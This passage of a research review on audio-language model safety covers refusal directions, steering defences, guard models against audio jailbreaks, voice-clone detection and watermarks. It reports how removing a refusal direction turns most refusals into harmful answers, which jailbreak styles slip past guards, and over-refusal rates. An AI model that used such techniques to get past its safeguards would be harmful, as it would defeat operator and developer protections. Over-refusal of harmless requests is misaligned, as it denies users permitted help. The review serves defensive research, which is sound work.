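The researchers also gave the written requests directly to the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni and computed a direction from those. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Transfer from speech to text was weaker. On written requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76, so they overlap heavily but are not the same.

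This is good evidence that the model refuses spoken and written requests in much the same way. However, the recordings were word-for-word readings of the written requests, so the model may form something like an internal transcript and treat it as text. Shared wording does not fully explain the effect, which was still 75% as large on 47 paraphrased recordings. Foo and Lee did not test requests where the risk depends on the speaker's voice, such as a young child asking how to use a power drill. An internal transcript would not help the model recognise that kind of risk.

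### Limits of the refusal margin

The −7.10 partly reflects how the researchers phrased the requests. The harmful ones were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction may encode the difference in style. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. But directions computed from two sets of harmless requests, which should have nothing to do with refusal, changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight cases. The evidence that this direction is specific to harm is therefore much weaker than it appears from the −7.10 alone, and Foo and Lee call it only "refusal-linked".

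A probe could not have located the effect because harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at every layer of the language model tested (AUROC of at least 0.997), including layer 8, where removing the direction did almost nothing. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. This could be because later layers compensate when only one early layer is changed, but the range also includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

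The margin also covers only the first token, and a model can start with "Sure" and still give a harmless answer. The table shows how many refusals turned into harmful answers when the researchers removed the direction at the layer listed. It leaves out Audio Flamingo 3 because the researchers tested that model's direction on the same requests they used to compute it.

| Model | Layer | Original margin | Change | Sum | Refusals that became harmful answers |
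|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16 | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 18 | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 20 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 20 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

Adding each model's change in margin to its original margin accounts for much of the difference. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with such high margins that they probably remained more likely to open with a refusal. The sums are only a rough guide, because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs. They also don't predict the order within each pair, since Voxtral's margin fell further below zero than Qwen2.5-Omni's but fewer of its answers changed.

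### Balanced refusal rate

A defence could prevent every harmful answer by refusing all requests, so a useful test has to include harmless ones that sound similar. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, paired harmful spoken questions such as "How can I make a fake bank statement?" with harmless ones such as "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" They combined the refusal rates $RR$ for the two sets into a balanced refusal rate:

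$$\text{BRR} = \frac{RR_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - RR_{\text{safe}})}{2}$$

Without any defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the safe ones. Averaging the share of harmful questions refused and the share of safe questions answered gives a score of (0.620 + 0.784) / 2 = 70.2%. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. A stricter written prompt raised the refusal rates to 90.0% and 63.6%, which lowered the score to (0.900 + 0.364) / 2 = 63.2% because refusals of safe questions rose more than refusals of harmful ones.

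The formula treats both errors as equally bad, and the safe questions are deliberately difficult. On AirBench, a collection of ordinary questions about speech, music and other sounds, the same prompt raised refusals only from 1.2% to 2.6%. A company whose users rarely ask borderline questions might reasonably accept that increase.

The refusal counts are rough. Software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer that advised the user to avoid sharing a password would count.

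Background sound can also show that an alarming sentence is harmless. Someone who asks how to kill an opponent while a video game plays in the background is probably asking about the game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on such recordings, with settings that included games, cooking, sports and emergencies. Over-refusal ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Adding a written description of the background reduced over-refusal in every model, so the models were making too little use of the sound itself.

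Telling GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering lowered its over-refusal rate from 43.0% to 18.0%. The reported result covers only harmless recordings. A model that relies too much on background sound would be easy to fool, because anyone can play game sounds behind a harmful request.

### Steering vectors from spoken examples fail

Lin and colleagues first tried steering with two kinds of vector already used on text models, both computed from 100 pairs of spoken questions. The first was the average for safe questions minus the average for harmful ones. The second was the average for harmful questions the model refused minus the average for harmful questions it answered.

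Both backfired on Qwen2-Audio, where the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with the safe-minus-harmful vector and to 90.8% with the refused-minus-answered one. For three newer models, the paper gives the balanced rate and the refusal rate for safe questions, from which the refusal rate for harmful questions follows:

| Model | No steering | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
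|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.6% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 91.6% | 31.2% | 48.8% |
| Voxtral Mini | 43.2% | 30.8% | 36.0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that harmful and safe speech lie too far apart inside the model for steering to move one towards the other. As evidence, they report a CKA similarity between harmful and safe questions of 0.06 for speech and 0.67 for text. But CKA subtracts each set's average before comparing the sets, so it ignores the difference between the averages, and that difference is the steering vector. Their conclusion also conflicts with the results of Foo and Lee, who derived a direction from speech that strongly affected refusal.

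The safe-minus-harmful vector probably failed because it points the wrong way. Adding it moves the model's representation of a harmful request towards "safe", which makes refusal less likely. Foo and Lee subtracted in the opposite order, and adding their direction to harmless requests raised the refusal margin by 7.24. Adding the reverse should therefore reduce refusals, and the table shows that it did. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which both teams tested, refusals of harmful questions almost disappeared.

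Results for Kimi-Audio support this explanation. Adding the safe-minus-harmful vector raised its harmful answers from 15.6% to 72.4%, yet its balanced rate also rose, from 61.4% to 68.8%. If refusals of harmful questions fell, the balanced rate could rise only if refusals of safe questions fell even more. The vector therefore seems to have suppressed refusals in general. Subtracting it would be an easy test, although that would probably increase over-refusal.

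The refused-minus-answered vector points towards refusal, like the direction that Roh and colleagues measured, so it should have made the models refuse more. The order of subtraction therefore cannot explain why it failed. Small samples may be part of the reason, since Qwen3-Omni gave harmful answers to only about 7% of the test questions and its average for answered questions may come from only a few examples. But Qwen2-Audio, which answered about half of the questions, had the worst result.

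The questions a model refuses may also differ in subject from those it answers. If it refuses questions about drugs and answers questions about fraud, the vector partly encodes that difference in subject. That could make the vector useless, but it does not explain why refusals fell in all three models in the table. Measuring the angle between this vector and the one from Foo and Lee in Qwen2.5-Omni would show whether it points towards refusal.

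### A refusal vector from text

SARSteer, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, keeps the recording the same and changes the text that accompanies it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 100 harmful spoken questions with the usual typed instruction, then again with "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. The difference between the average activations is the vector $v$.
2. Run the model on 100 safe questions and find the ten directions along which their activations vary most. These are the columns of a matrix $U$.
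3. Delete those directions from $v$, so that steering disturbs safe requests less:

$$v_\perp = v - UU^\top v$$

4. Add $0.1\,v_\perp$ to the activations in each layer while the model answers.

Because of step 3, steering leaves the activations unchanged along those ten directions.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, paired questions | 51.6% → 10.8% | 15.6% → 10.0% |
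| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 27.5% → 13.4% | 12.5% → 6.1% |
| Harmful answers, AJailBench (audio jailbreaks) | 48.8% → 18.0% | 17.0% → 11.0% |
| Balanced refusal rate, paired questions | 70.2% → 80.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| General ability on AirBench (out of 10) | 7.43 → 7.53 | 7.20 → 7.10 |

Without step 3, harmful answers to the paired questions were about as rare as with it, but the balanced rate was lower, so the deletion in that step seems to protect safe requests.

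It is hard to see how the method improved Kimi-Audio's balanced rate so much. Before steering, roughly 84% of harmful questions got no harmful answer. If the model refused all of these, it must also have refused about 62% of the safe questions. After steering, it could have refused at most 22% of the safe ones. The vector was meant to cause refusals without affecting safe requests, yet it appears to have removed most refusals of safe requests. The phrase list may account for some of this drop, because steering could have changed the wording of helpful answers.

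The newer models benefited much less. Harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 31.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 34.0% to 30.0% in Voxtral Mini and from 7.2% to 5.2% in Qwen3-Omni. The balanced rate rose from 71.8% to 80.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it fell by 2.2 percentage points in Voxtral Mini and 1.3 in Qwen3-Omni. Over-refusal stayed at or below 1.6% in all three. By contrast, a strict prompt cut Voxtral Mini's harmful answers to 2.4% but made it refuse 54.0% of the safe questions.

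It is also unclear what SARSteer's vector represents. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) could cause or suppress refusals of harmful requests in two text models with a single direction. When a prompt ordered the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control refusal, and removing the safety direction had little effect. SARSteer's vector comes from an added refusal sentence rather than the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may differ from the direction Foo and Lee found.

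Part of the vector may just reflect the presence of an extra sentence. Lin and colleagues tried four refusal texts, and each improved safety on at least one model, but a neutral sentence such as "The shop opens at nine" would be a better control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that steering in general is unsuitable as a principled safety mechanism because it reduces a rich internal structure to a coarse control.

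### Text directions applied to images and video

Refusal directions computed from text also work on images, with a correction that may matter for audio. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (June 2026) computed directions from written requests and used them to steer models that accept images and video. Unsafe images usually triggered more refusals than safe ones. But at one layer of Google's Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The activations for nearly all images pointed towards refusal, whatever the images showed.

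To correct this, the researchers averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracted the average $\mu$ from the activation $h$ for each new image. They then steered only if the result still pointed along the refusal direction $d$:

$$s = \max\big(0,\ (h - \mu)\cdot d\big)\, d$$

Suppose the coloured images score 6 on average along the refusal direction, a holiday photo scores 5 and a violent image scores 8. Without the correction, all of them look like candidates for refusal. The correction subtracts the average of 6, so the holiday photo scores −1 and the model treats it normally, while the violent image scores 2 and the model is pushed towards refusing it.

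With this method, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, and 2.2% of safe ones, up from 0.1%. The correction reduced the share of safe images refused by another model, Molmo2, from 99.2% to 7.3%. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 50.8% to 38.2%.

D'Incà and colleagues did not test audio, where the shift may go the other way. Savoldi and colleagues found that adding silence or noise to a typed request made most open models less safe, which suggests the mere presence of audio can move activations away from refusal. Researchers could check this by averaging the activations for silence and noise and measuring where the average lies along the refusal direction.

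### Guard models and defensive prompts

Steering requires access to a model's parameters, but a company can put a separate guard model in front of any audio-language model. Feng and colleagues tested one such guard, VoiceShield, which classifies the recording before the main model receives it. They compared it with a written prompt telling the main model to refuse harmful requests, averaging the results over ten open models.

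| Attack | Harmful answers, no defence | With guard | With defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly stated jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmless material around the request | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Speaking style, any of 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Altered signal, any of 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
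| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The guard caught nearly all openly stated jailbreaks but hardly any of the attacks that vary the speaking style. The prompt worked against every attack, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests.

Neither defence looks worthwhile if refusing a harmless request counts as much as answering a harmful one. If we count every failed attack as a refusal and average over the five attacks, the balanced refusal rate would be 77% with no defence, 75% with the guard and 73% with the prompt. Most companies would not weigh the two errors equally, because a usable answer about weapons could do far more harm than a refused cooking question. The choice depends on how much worse a harmful answer is and how often people try to get one.

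The guard took only 0.14 seconds per request, and when it blocked a request early, the main model didn't have to generate an answer. The prompt seemed to reduce the average time for answered requests from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds, but the 4.5-second average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered. Such times are hard to compare across studies. *AudioGuard* (2026), for example, ran its guard on a local graphics card and called commercial models over the internet, so its figures reflect waiting time, not computation.

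### Retraining the model

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, changed the language model itself. They took 700 harmful questions, such as how to teach a dog to kill cats, and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each as a similar harmless one, such as how to teach a dog to befriend cats. A synthetic voice read both versions. The researchers computed a vector $V$ from harmful questions with a typed order to refuse, minus harmless questions, and kept only the entries that most increased the score of "I", the usual first token of a refusal. Training then moved the model's final activation for each question $x$ from its original value $f_0(x)$ towards a target:

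$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_0(x) + V & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ f_0(x) - V & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

The retrained model can therefore learn to shift harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts both the same way. Across three generations of Qwen models, safety improved and over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average. Training took about 35 minutes on two A100 GPUs.

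This method needs enough training examples to work. When Lin and colleagues repeated it on Qwen2-Audio with their own 100 examples, the rate of harmful answers went from 51.6% to 52.4%, compared with 10.8% for SARSteer. Retraining also took 1,145 seconds, compared with 266 for SARSteer. These results show that SARSteer works with less data, but not that it would beat retraining on the full 1,400 questions.

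*AEGIS* combines detection with retraining, and its reported results are the best of any defence here. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that successful jailbreaks leave clear signs of risk in the model's middle layers, but later layers fail to turn them into a refusal. This fits the suggestion by Roh and colleagues that weakened models still recognise harmful requests. *AEGIS* therefore checks each request with a classifier in the middle layers and switches on small additional networks in the later layers only if the classifier detects a risk. Across six models and three collections of audio jailbreaks, this cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, with only a marginal increase in over-refusal.

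These figures cannot be compared directly with those for VoiceShield or SARSteer, since the models and attacks differ. A fair test would also include attackers who know about the classifier and search for recordings it misses, because VoiceShield handled openly stated jailbreaks well but failed when attackers could try 20 speaking styles.

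## How voices are cloned and how clones are detected

Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person. Current models can do this from a few seconds of recording (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *RVCBench*). Unlike audio jailbreaks, which mislead a model, cloned voices mislead people. A father may think he hears his daughter asking for money, or a bank that identifies callers by their voices may accept an impostor.

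### From a short sample to a new sentence

A cloning model receives text and a sample of the voice it should copy. Some models compress the sample into a speaker representation, a single vector that is similar for different recordings of the same person. Others use the sample as an audio prompt, converting it into a sequence of codes and continuing that sequence with codes for the new speech, much as a language model continues a paragraph in the same style.

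The generator produces the new speech. Jin and colleagues sort 18 open models into three families. Autoregressive models predict audio codes one after another. Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and refine a whole stretch of sound in several steps. Hybrid models use a language model to plan the speech and diffusion or flow to fill in the sound. The decoder of a neural codec, or a similar network called a vocoder, then turns the result into a waveform.

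Codes greatly reduce the number of values a speech generator has to predict. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya1, a speech generator built on the text model Llama. Maya1 predicts coarse codes for rhythm about 12 times a second and finer codes about 23 and 47 times a second. The total is roughly 80 codes per second of speech, compared with the 16,000 waveform measurements per second that Whisper receives.

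Voice conversion is a related technique that starts from a recording instead of a text. It keeps the words and changes the voice.

Some people try to protect their recordings by adding faint noise that disrupts cloning. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one such method lowered the similarity between CosyVoice's clones and the real speaker from 0.58 to 0.30. For a newer model, Higgs TTS 3, the similarity fell only from 0.56 to 0.48.

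### What listeners can still hear

Listeners can notice that a clone is not the person it imitates, or that the voice is synthetic. Tang and Groh (2026) tested the first ability in *VIPBench* by asking 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures.

| Pair of recordings | "Same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
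| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A person and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Two different people | 26% |
| A person and a clone of someone else | 27% |

The 59% is only 10 points below the 69% for real recordings. People often fail to recognise an unfamiliar voice from one recording to the next, so a clone does not have to be perfect. The test was also harder because, when a pair contained two different people, they shared a gender, an age group and a broad dialect group. In 78% of the judgments, the listener did not correctly name the first speaker, so we can infer little from the averages about a parent listening to a child.

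Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly only 37% of the time. In many other studies, people's accuracy at detecting cloned voices was between 60% and 80%, and it could vary by up to 20% depending on the generator.

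Listeners do worse when the clones are better. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with a commercial system in which listeners mistook clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and participants did worse than chance. They treated hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, although current generators can imitate these. They also often judged real people to be artificial.

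These experiments measure whether a clone can fool people, not how often criminals use one. Fraud reports are an unreliable guide to how often that happens. Totals for all impostor scams include callers who lied about who they were without cloning a voice. Counts of reported voice clones miss victims who never suspected a clone and include victims who wrongly suspected one.

### Speech encoders as detectors

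Many current detectors work like the probes that researchers use to study encoder layers. A pre-trained encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R (its multilingual relative) or WavLM, turns a recording into vectors, and a classifier uses them to label the recording real or fake. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public ranking of detectors, also includes some built on HuBERT and Whisper.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) use an especially simple version in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*. They keep WavLM, XLS-R and two speaker-recognition networks frozen, train a linear classifier on the vectors from each, and average the four probabilities with fixed weights. In a 2026 competition, their system caught every fake the participating teams made, but it also flagged as fake 11.25% of the real recordings that the organisers had held back.

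Signs of synthesis can appear at any depth of an encoder, so Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speech*, combine all 24 layers of XLS-R:

$$H = \sum_{l=1}^{24} \alpha_l H_l, \qquad \alpha_l = \frac{e^{w_l}}{\sum_{j=1}^{24} e^{w_j}}$$

$H_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and training gives the most useful layers the largest weights $w_l$. The detector adds a second encoder for general sounds and covers speech, singing, music and environmental sound. It did worst on speech, with an F1 score of 84%, compared with 97 to 98% for the others.

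### The equal error rate

A detector gives each recording a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. If higher scores mean "more likely fake", a threshold $\tau$ leads to two error rates:

$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{fakes scoring below } \tau}{\text{all fakes}}, \qquad \text{FRR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{real recordings scoring } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all real recordings}}$$

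The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of fakes that pass as real, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of real recordings that the detector flags as fake. Raising the threshold for flagging a recording increases the FAR and lowers the FRR. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

Suppose five real recordings score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five fakes score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

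| Threshold | Fakes accepted | Real recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0% |

The equal error rate is 20%. Guessing would give 50%, and a rate above 50% means the detector tends to score fake speech as more authentic than real speech.

Researchers find the threshold for the equal error rate after the test, when they know which recordings are fake. A bank has to set its threshold in advance, so its error rate may be much higher.

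### Unfamiliar generators

Detectors can be very accurate on older test collections. Singh and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 0.82% for wav2vec 2.0 with the AASIST classifier on part of ASVspoof 2021, one of a series of public challenges. Accuracy on speech from newer generators varies widely.

Jin and colleagues tested nine detectors on clones from 22 models. A version of AASIST without a speech encoder had an equal error rate of 3.33% on clones from PlayDiffusion and 57.00% on clones from CosyVoice. Detectors with speech encoders did better but still had high error rates on some clones. The error rate ranged from 0.67% to 37% for a detector built on WavLM, and from 0% to 46% for XLS-R-SLS, which learns how much weight to give each layer of XLS-R.

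Other studies found similar ranges for XLS-R-SLS. They include *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) and *AUDETER* (2025), which covers many recent generators.

| Study | Generator with a low error rate | Generator with a high error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* | FastSpeech2, 2.6% | Matcha-TTS, 48.4% |
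| *AUDETER*, crowdsourced speech | YourTTS, 6.1% | Spark-TTS, 64.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | OZSpeech, 0% | Qwen3-TTS, 46.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Dia2, 7.1% | MeloTTS, 27.1% |

Factors other than the generator also contribute to this variation. For clones from F5-TTS, XLS-R-SLS had an error rate of 60.0% on the crowdsourced speech in *AUDETER* but only 7.3% in the tests by Jin and colleagues. The two evaluations used different real recordings, texts and clip lengths. Two thirds of the clones in *RVCBench* were of scam scripts, which usually lasted more than 20 seconds, while the rest were of ordinary sentences lasting a few seconds.

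Some newer generators are easier to detect than their predecessors. All nine detectors had lower error rates on Fish Audio S2 than on the earlier FishSpeech, and on Higgs TTS 3 than on the earlier Higgs model.

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight pre-trained detectors, without further training, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best detector, which works on spectrograms and does not use a speech encoder, had an equal error rate of 28.98%. The four detectors built on wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder, had rates between 39% and 56%. One of these was trained on the same dataset as the best detector, ASVspoof 5, but had an error rate of 51.53%, so using a speech encoder does not guarantee better results on new generators.

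The test also included altered versions of the fakes. MP3 compression raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while white noise lowered it to as little as 17.4%. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. But they altered only the synthetic recordings, so a detector could do better by treating noise as a sign of a fake. Adding the same noise to the real recordings would show whether noise makes fakes easier to detect.

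In January 2026, Singh and colleagues tested detectors on 12,000 clips from three text-to-speech systems. XLS-R-SLS did best on Dia2, with an error rate of 7.07%, and worst on MeloTTS, at 27.10%. A detector built on Whisper did best on MeloTTS, at 17.05%, followed by Dia2 at 27.20% and Maya1 at 35.95%. Singh and colleagues attribute these differences to the different kinds of traces that the generators leave. However, the detectors also differed in their classifiers and training, and the paper is inconsistent about which type of generator MeloTTS is.

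Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI and describe the company's own detector as nearly perfect. They report only its F1 scores, between 0.985 and 0.999, and not its equal error rate, so readers can't fully compare it with the other detectors.

### What detectors rely on

A detector that fails on new generators may have learned quirks of its training recordings instead of features of synthetic speech. Silence is the best-known example. If the fakes in a training set start immediately while the real recordings begin with half a second of room noise, a detector can score well by checking the opening, but it will fail when someone trims the real recordings. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* cites studies from 2018 onwards on such non-speech cues, including a 2021 study of what detectors trained on ASVspoof learn.

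*Why Do You Say It Like That?* examines a detector that combines a frozen WavLM with a small convolutional network. The paper applies Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses gradients to score how strongly each moment of the audio supports "real" or "fake". It then uses Whisper and an alignment program to match the scores to phonemes and pauses.

The detector drew most of its evidence from speech, but 7 to 25% of the total score, depending on the generator, fell on pauses and other stretches without speech. Support for "real" peaked near the boundaries between sounds, and support for "fake" peaked within the sounds themselves. No phoneme was a reliable sign of a fake for every generator and speaker. The generator explained 13.5% of the variation in the importance of the vowel in "go", the largest share for any phoneme.

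These maps show where the detector's vectors carried evidence. Because WavLM mixes information between frames, that evidence may have come from elsewhere in the audio. The researchers did not test whether removing phonemes changed the decision.

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, on WavLM. They used Integrated Gradients to find the most influential moments in 100 recordings, and three researchers spent about 40 hours listening to these moments and labelling what they heard. AASIST appeared to rely on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual phonemes, and SLS on word boundaries and missing frequencies.

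To check this, the team changed the vectors across the whole test collection. In one change, they replaced most of each silent frame's vector with the average for silence in real recordings. In another, they replaced the vector of each frame containing loud speech sounds with the average of its neighbours.

| Measure | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, unchanged | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
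| Equal error rate, silence replaced | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Fakes accepted at the old threshold, silence replaced | 99.99% | 5.50% | 47.01% |
| Equal error rate, loud sounds replaced | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |

Staněk and colleagues take the 99.99% as confirming that AASIST depends on silence. But its equal error rate rose by only one percentage point. The change made almost every recording look more real to AASIST, though it still rated most fakes as less real than the real recordings. With a new threshold, it would have worked nearly as well as before. Silence strongly affects its scores, but AASIST must also use other evidence to tell fakes from real speech.

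The test with loud sounds contradicts the labels more directly. CA-MHFA seemed to rely on phonemes, so replacing these sounds should have hurt it most, but only AASIST did worse. The researchers suggest that AASIST treated the edit itself as a sign of a fake, and that CA-MHFA relied on other consonants instead. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. Replacing random stretches of the same length would help test the first explanation.

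Most of the errors that all three detectors made with high confidence involved heavily compressed recordings. Reducing the difference between loud and quiet sounds, which imitates part of the effect of compression, raised the share of real recordings flagged as fake from 4–5% to 8–12% at the same threshold. Phone calls are also compressed, so false alarms may be more common there than in tests on clean recordings.

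### Have explanations improved detection?

So far, explanations have improved detection very little. Because the three classifiers seemed to use different cues, Staněk and colleagues combined their scores, which lowered the equal error rate from 3.98% for the best single classifier to 3.77%. They think the gain was small because all three fail on compressed speech. Training on more compressed recordings might help more, but they did not test this.

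Kim and colleagues also found that adding different encoders improved their system, while choosing different layers, altering the training or test recordings and recalibrating the scores did not. They argue that a forger has to evade every encoder, because a defender needs only one to detect a flaw. That would be true if one detection were enough to flag a recording, but their system averages the encoders' probabilities, so several low probabilities can outweigh a high one. Flagging a recording whenever any encoder detects a flaw would also increase false alarms. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of real recordings would together flag $1-0.95^4$, or 19%.

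### False alarms when fakes are rare

There is a reasonable case for using detectors. They can be more accurate than people on generators similar to those they were trained on, they can check every call, and, unlike watermarks, they need no cooperation from whoever made the clone. The difficulty is that almost all calls are genuine. If a share $\pi$ of calls are fake, the probability that a flagged call really is fake is

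$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FAR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FRR}}$$

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, ten of them with cloned voices, and its detector misses 4% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 4% of genuine ones. It will catch nine or ten of the clones and flag about 4,000 genuine calls. Only about one flagged call in 420 will be fake, so the bank cannot treat a flag as proof of fraud.

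A flag from the same detector is much stronger evidence when fakes are common. If half of the disputed recordings sent to a forensic laboratory were fake, 96% of those the detector flagged would be fake. This holds only if the 4% error rate also applies to the generator that made the fakes, and investigators often do not know which generator was used.

Setting a detector to miss fewer fakes causes more false alarms. When Singh and colleagues set XLS-R-SLS to let only 1% of MeloTTS's fakes pass, it flagged 85.30% of real recordings as fake. False alarms may also affect some people more than others. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, the detector's scores differed significantly between men and women for 15 of 16 types of fake, and the cues it used in real speech also differed by gender.

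The bank could instead raise its threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of genuine calls. If the detector still caught half of the clones, it would flag about 100 customers and five clones a day. Staff could follow up every flagged call by phoning the customer on the number the bank already has, which would delay honest customers only briefly. The other five clones would get through, and perhaps all ten would if they came from a generator whose clones the detector is bad at catching.

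## Watermarks, consent checks and laws for synthetic voices

An audio watermark is a signal that a company hides in the speech it generates so that matching software can recognise the speech later. Unlike detectors that look for traces of synthesis, a watermark works only if whoever runs the generator adds it. Product rules and laws are meant to make companies add watermarks, or to prevent voices from being cloned in the first place.

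### How a watermark gets into a recording

Most current systems use two neural networks, an embedder and a detector, which developers train together. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, describe the usual approach, in which the embedder makes small changes to finished speech. In the simplest version, it adds a faint signal $w$ to the waveform $x$:

$$x_w = x + w(x, m)$$

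The message $m$ is a string of bits that might identify the generator or the customer. The speech is often 20 to 30 decibels stronger than the added signal (100 to 1,000 times its power). During training, software distorts the marked speech before it reaches the detector, so the embedder learns to hide the message where it will survive distortion.

The detector reads a message from every recording, marked or not. If the bits it reads from unmarked speech are random, the chance that at least $k$ of $K$ bits match the company's message is

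$$P = \frac{1}{2^K}\sum_{i=k}^{K}\binom{K}{i}$$

With a 16-bit message, requiring a perfect match gives one false alarm in 65,536 unmarked recordings, but a single damaged bit then causes the detector to miss the watermark. Accepting at least 13 matching bits tolerates three errors and raises the false alarm rate to about 1.1%. A company tracing a clip to one of 100 customers has to compare it with 100 messages. At the same tolerance, about two thirds of unmarked recordings would match at least one by chance, so tracing requires longer messages.

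A company can run the embedder on finished speech from any generator or build the marking into the generator. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note in *CRAW* that a built-in mark requires retraining the generator and cannot protect existing recordings. However, it avoids a separate marking step, which someone running a downloaded model could skip. Built-in marks are not necessarily more robust. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that several of them change only the vocoder, which is trained to stay close to the original sound, so the mark is still a faint addition.

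### Audibility, message length and robustness

A stronger watermark survives more distortion but is easier to hear. A longer message spreads the same faint signal over more bits, so each bit is easier to lose. Suppose a distortion has a 10% chance of flipping each bit. A 16-bit message then arrives intact 19% of the time, and a 48-bit message 0.6% of the time. The simplest kind of error-correcting code repeats the message. If the embedder uses the 48 bits to send the 16-bit message three times, and the detector takes a majority vote on each bit, the message arrives intact 63% of the time.

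Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, measured how sound quality changed as a watermark carrying a 32-bit message was made more robust. More training against the neural codec EnCodec raised the share of bits recovered after the audio passed through that codec from 78.8% to 97.1%. Sound quality fell from 3.727 to 3.427 on PESQ, an automatic measure with a maximum of about 4.5. If bit errors were independent, all 32 bits would be recovered from only about 39% of recordings, even at the 97.1% rate.

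### Why neural codecs erase watermarks

Codecs save space by discarding detail that listeners do not need, so they can remove an inaudible watermark. MP3 discards some of this detail. A neural codec goes further and rebuilds the speech from a short list of codes, losing anything the codes do not represent.

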